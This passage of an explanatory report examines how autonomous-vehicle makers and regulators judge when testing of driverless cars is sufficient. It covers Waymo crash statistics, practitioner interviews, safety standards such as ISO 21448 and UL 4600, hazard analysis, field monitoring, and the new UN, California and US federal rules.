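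Crashes can also cluster on a smaller scale, when one collision involves two vehicles from the same fleet. In January 2026, a collision in Tempe pushed two cars into two Waymo vehicles, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*. A crash in Phoenix on 16 November also involved two Waymo vehicles and left one person with life-threatening injuries, according to Wong (2026), *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. The usual intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they are a little too narrow when one event is counted twice.

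### Harm that the crash rate leaves out

Crash rates leave out cases where a car breaks the law or gets in the way without hitting anything. The Dallas Express reports that police in Austin documented robotaxis ignoring officers' hand signals, driving through construction barricades and blocking emergency vehicles that were on their way to a shooting. If someone died because a blocked ambulance arrived too late, crash rates would not include that death. In Dallas, a Waymo car ran a red light that the company said was "heavily dimmed".

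Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but the comparison doesn't count it.

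## How companies and regulators decide that testing is enough

Companies have no agreed formula for deciding when to stop testing a driverless car. *In the Driver's Seat*, which appeared in July 2026, draws on interviews with nine practitioners about how they decide. They worked for nine companies in six countries (China, Sweden, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium), and each interview lasted about an hour.

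The practitioners said their test plans vary with the function, the ODD and the maturity of the software. They first work out what they need to show, then choose a kind of test that can show it. Simulation may be enough for some driving behaviour, but it can't expose a hardware fault or a delayed signal, so tests for those use the real computer or the whole vehicle. Two interviewees wanted to move whatever they could into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

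### How testers decide to stop

One engineering manager compares the results with requirements that the team set before testing. Others use performance and coverage scores to decide whether they need more tests. Two said they rely partly on experience when the scores are inconclusive, and two said time and resources also limit how much they test.

Two practitioners described a "data saturation" rule, under which they are ready to move on once the cars have gathered enough driving data and behaved as expected over those miles. This works for common situations, but by the 3/*p* rule, a million miles without a surprise supports only the claim that surprises occur fewer than three times per million miles.

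A stricter version would count how often each kind of failure has appeared. Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven gives the Good–Turing estimate, which is an estimate of how often failures of unseen kinds occur. In the earlier example of a system with 1,000 equally rare faults, a test of five million miles would on average reveal about 48 faults exactly once. The estimate is then one unseen failure per 105,000 miles, which is the true rate for that system. The estimate assumes that the roads and the software stay the same, and that engineers can tell whether two failures have the same cause.

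One interviewee said that certification scenarios set a minimum standard for the final release decision, and comparison with human drivers sets a higher one. Another uses a diagram to link each safety claim to its evidence, but said that "safe enough" remains hard to define. None of the criteria they described quantifies the residual risk.

### Failures that testers cannot reproduce

A system tester in China described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions. The test team, the system's owners and outside suppliers often have to work together to trace one, and the interviewees knew of no general remedy.

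Suppose a test fails in one run out of 50. If engineers repeat it 20 times, they have a 67% chance of missing the failure. After changing the software, they need about 150 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure is now rarer than before, and a team with a deadline may well stop earlier.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* traces part of this problem to how autopilots are designed. Coverage measures assume that if an autopilot completes a manoeuvre from one starting point, it would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots in that comparison lacked this consistency or a related consistency between hard and easy tests. The paper recommends designing autopilots to have both from the start, because testers cannot otherwise get strong guarantees.

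The nine practitioners also described more ordinary obstacles. One had trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions, partly because of restrictions on moving data across borders. Another said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the vehicle's computer, so they have to test it again. Teams on tight schedules sometimes have to accept known limitations.

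Earlier interviews suggest that these complaints are not new. *In the Driver's Seat* cites a 2022 study by Beringhoff and colleagues that identified 31 testing challenges from interviews with experts. Also in 2022, Lou and colleagues combined interviews, questionnaires and a literature review to compare academic research with industry's needs. *In the Driver's Seat* groups its 13 challenges by how they weaken the evidence for a release, so its lower count does not mean that problems have disappeared.

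Nine interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If 30% of companies had a problem, a random sample of nine would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If 5% had it, the chance would be 37%. This sample was not random, since the researchers recruited seven of the nine through people they already knew. None of the nine was based in the United States, where most of the public recall evidence comes from, and the researchers did not inspect any company's tests.

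### Methods that cover what tests leave out

Three standards each cover part of the work. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a processor loses power. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could control it, and the rating determines how rigorous the development must be. The control factor is hard to apply to a car without a driver.

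ISO 21448 covers hazards in a system that has no such malfunction but whose design or performance falls short. The Tempe crash is an example, because Uber's software discarded the woman's tracking history as its designers intended. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers make the known hazardous situations safer and search for unknown ones so they can make those safer too. Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that open environments and AI create uncertainty that carries over into safety assurance, particularly for the risks ISO 21448 covers.

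UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for an autonomous product. The company is expected to state its claims, explain why the evidence supports them and have someone independent assess the result. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls to consider but does not require a set mileage or a pass-or-fail road test. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to reveal when a claim in the safety case is false.

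#### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the experiment with 27 programs, later developed. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw every person or program that can command the vehicle, with the information each one receives. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

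- fails to give the command
- gives it when it shouldn't
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- ends it too soon or continues it too long.

Finally, they look for ways each of these could happen. Before anyone writes the code, STPA can reveal that one function may cancel another's command. But it covers only what the diagram shows, so engineers who draw only the software in the car will miss faults in its training data.

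#### Monitoring the car while it drives

A runtime monitor checks the car's planned or actual behaviour and intervenes if it breaks a limit, for example by leaving too little distance to stop. The monitor can catch a failure that no test triggered, because it only has to detect the dangerous result, not its cause. It still depends on correct information about the road.

Gradual release limits the number of cars that carry a new fault while the company watches for trouble. One practitioner in the interview study described releasing in phases with a mileage target for each. The quality of the company's monitoring matters as much as the pace of the release. Suppose a company installs new software on 5% of a fleet that drives four million miles a week. Those cars cover 400,000 miles in two weeks. A fault that leads to one police citation per 1.5 million miles has only a 23% chance of producing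 a citation in that time. If the company's own monitoring detects ten events for every citation, the chance of noticing the fault rises to 93%.

### An example: staying stopped for a school bus

A safety case can combine these methods to address one requirement. Suppose a company claims that once a car has stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, it moves off too early, before the arm folds back, in fewer than one encounter in 10,000.

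By the 3/*p* rule, the company needs 30,000 realistic encounters without an early departure to support the claim. If a car meets a stopped bus once in 5,000 miles, a fleet driving four million miles a week will have 800 encounters a week during term and need about 38 school weeks to reach 30,000. The company will have to run most of the encounters in simulation and show that the simulator represents buses, children and surrounding traffic well enough.

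The tests should vary how long the bus's arm stays out, where the car stops, and what other vehicles do. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* warns of false acceptance, in which a car passes because the test hardly challenged it. For example, a car that always drives off after five seconds would pass if the simulated bus folded its arm after three. The opposite error is false rejection. If the arm comes out when the car is five metres away and travelling at 30 mph, no car could stop in time, so failing that test is not evidence of a software fault.

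For the hazard analysis, the engineers list everything that could end the stop too soon.

| What could end the stop | How it could happen | Rule the engineers add |
|---|---|---|
| The function that makes way for priority vehicles | It treats the bus as a vehicle that needs the car to move | This function cannot end the stop while the arm is out |
| A remote agent | The agent answers that the bus has no active signals | The car stays put if its own view of the arm disagrees |
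| Perception | A passing van hides the arm | The software assumes the arm is still out until it sees otherwise |
| A restart | The computer forgets why the car stopped | The restarted software checks for a loading bus before it moves |

Each row also becomes a set of tests run on the complete software. The analysis must also cover stops that last too long, for example when an ambulance is behind the car, and someone has to decide which duty comes first. The first row is easy to write after Waymo's 2025 recall, but before it, engineers would have had to notice that the priority function could end the stop, and to repeat the analysis when only the prediction software changed.

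In real-world driving, the failure to look for is a car that starts moving while a school bus's stop arm is still out. The company needs people to review a sample of the car's recordings, along with police reports and video from the buses, because a car whose software wrongly classifies the arm as folded will log a correct departure.

The company should decide in advance what it will do when the signal appears. At the claimed limit of one in 10,000, a fleet with 800 encounters a week has about an 8% chance each week of at least one early departure and a 0.3% chance of two or more. A reasonable plan would be to pause the rollout and investigate after the first event. After a second in the same week, the company would withdraw the claim, go back to the previous software and keep the cars away from school routes until it had found the cause. Under this plan, if Waymo had learned of the first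 events promptly, it would have acted by 25 September 2025, about five weeks before it decided to speed up its repair.

### What the United Nations rules require

Regulators increasingly ask for both a safety case and field monitoring. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer's main duties are to run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS, show that its simulators and other test tools are credible, monitor the vehicles in service, and fit them with data recorders. The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human.

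The rules set no numerical test of that standard. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft's performance requirements are qualitative. One, for example, is that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer must argue in a safety case that any remaining risk is reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) adds that a company must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is sufficient.

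One of the two legal texts is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. Each member country decides whether to put the regulation into national law. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, sets out how authorities approve vehicles before sale.

UN News expected the rules to apply in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date fits the legal notice for Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

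The European Union adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Monitoring on the scale regulators want may take longer. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as still conceptual, although an EU-funded project is developing a system for it.

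### Test miles and safety cases in California

California requires both a safety case and a set number of test miles. Under the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, most companies must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before they can offer commercial service. For heavy trucks, each stage is 500,000 miles.

By the 3/*p* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would support only the claim that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 30 times the reported rate for human drivers. A fault that occurs once in 1.5 million miles would have about a 6% chance of appearing in the full 100,000 miles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that California will be the only state to require a set number of miles, and contrasts this with research showing that proof of safety takes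 hundreds of millions of miles. The requirement makes more sense as a way to expose common problems before a service opens.

The safety case has to cover the rest. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to address functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. The first two are the subjects of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, respectively. The DMV may consult outside experts, but a company submits a description of how its evidence supports the case rather than all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and very long, and that no single safety standard covers these systems as a whole. Reviewers can therefore check the reasoning in the safety case more easily than the accuracy of the test results.

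A company must amend its permit for some changes, ranging from the level of automation to the days the cars operate, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Amending a commercial permit requires an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, 25,000 more test miles.

The rules also change what the DMV learns after it grants a permit. It no longer collects reports of every "disengagement", each time the automated mode switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution, because they gave little insight into safety. Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. California DMV's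 *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that the agency can restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or weather conditions without banning it.

### Federal policy in the United States

The federal government does not approve driverless cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, not how software should respond to a school bus. NHTSA has studied how 81 of the standards could apply to new vehicle designs, but adapting them would not add rules for how software should drive.

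NHTSA helped develop the UN text and asked for public comments on it in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Adoption by the UN does not change American law. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation published a strategy in September 2026 that includes plans for federal safety standards. In October, NHTSA sent a UN working group a list of potential chapters on automated driving. They include safety cases, work zones and behaviour after a crash, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Failures in the last two areas led to recalls at Waymo and Cruise.

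Congress has also considered a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, that would stop states from restricting an ADS if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. Who checked the safety case, and how thoroughly, would then matter much more.

### Safety cases that justify a decision already made

Critics say that a company that wants to launch will look for evidence in favour of launching. Its engineers write the safety case, choose its claims and know when managers want to launch. A similar problem preceded the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway and had treated the work as paperwork.

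Launch plans for driverless vehicles can create similar pressure. In September 2026, the trucking company Kodiak AI described its safety case for long-haul driving as 93% complete and said it was on track to begin commercial operations by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The company can still delay, so the planned date does not show that it would launch with a weak case. But the percentage of work completed is a poor measure of risk, because the last 7% may contain the hardest questions.

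Supporters of safety cases reply that companies would make the same decision without one, but would write down less of their reasoning. Outsiders can challenge specific claims in a written argument. The best protection is for the company to state, before launch, what result would disprove each claim and what it would do in response, and to let an independent assessor look for that result in the original data. A regulator that receives only a summary has to trust the company on much of this.

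### Finding faults on public roads

A more basic objection to gradual release is that it uses the public to find faults the company missed. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and other drivers do not choose to be involved with a driverless car.

No feasible test programme finds every rare fault, so any release involves some unknown risk. Delaying a service could also lead to more injuries if its cars are already safer than human drivers, as Waymo's injury figures suggest. That is a reason to run a service with a good safety record, but not to install a risky update on a fleet whose existing software works well.

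A second reply is that field monitoring can often catch a fault before it hurts anyone. The school-bus violations caused no known collisions, but each one was a warning. This works when harmless events greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and a fault appears only once in 20 million miles. Running the software on 5% of the fleet for two weeks would have a 2% chance of revealing the fault. After full release, the fault would appear about every five weeks.

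In the Cruise crash, the first known sign of the fault was the woman's injury. Monitoring could prevent a repeat, but the company could have protected her only by finding the fault before release, for example through a hazard analysis of when pulling over is dangerous.
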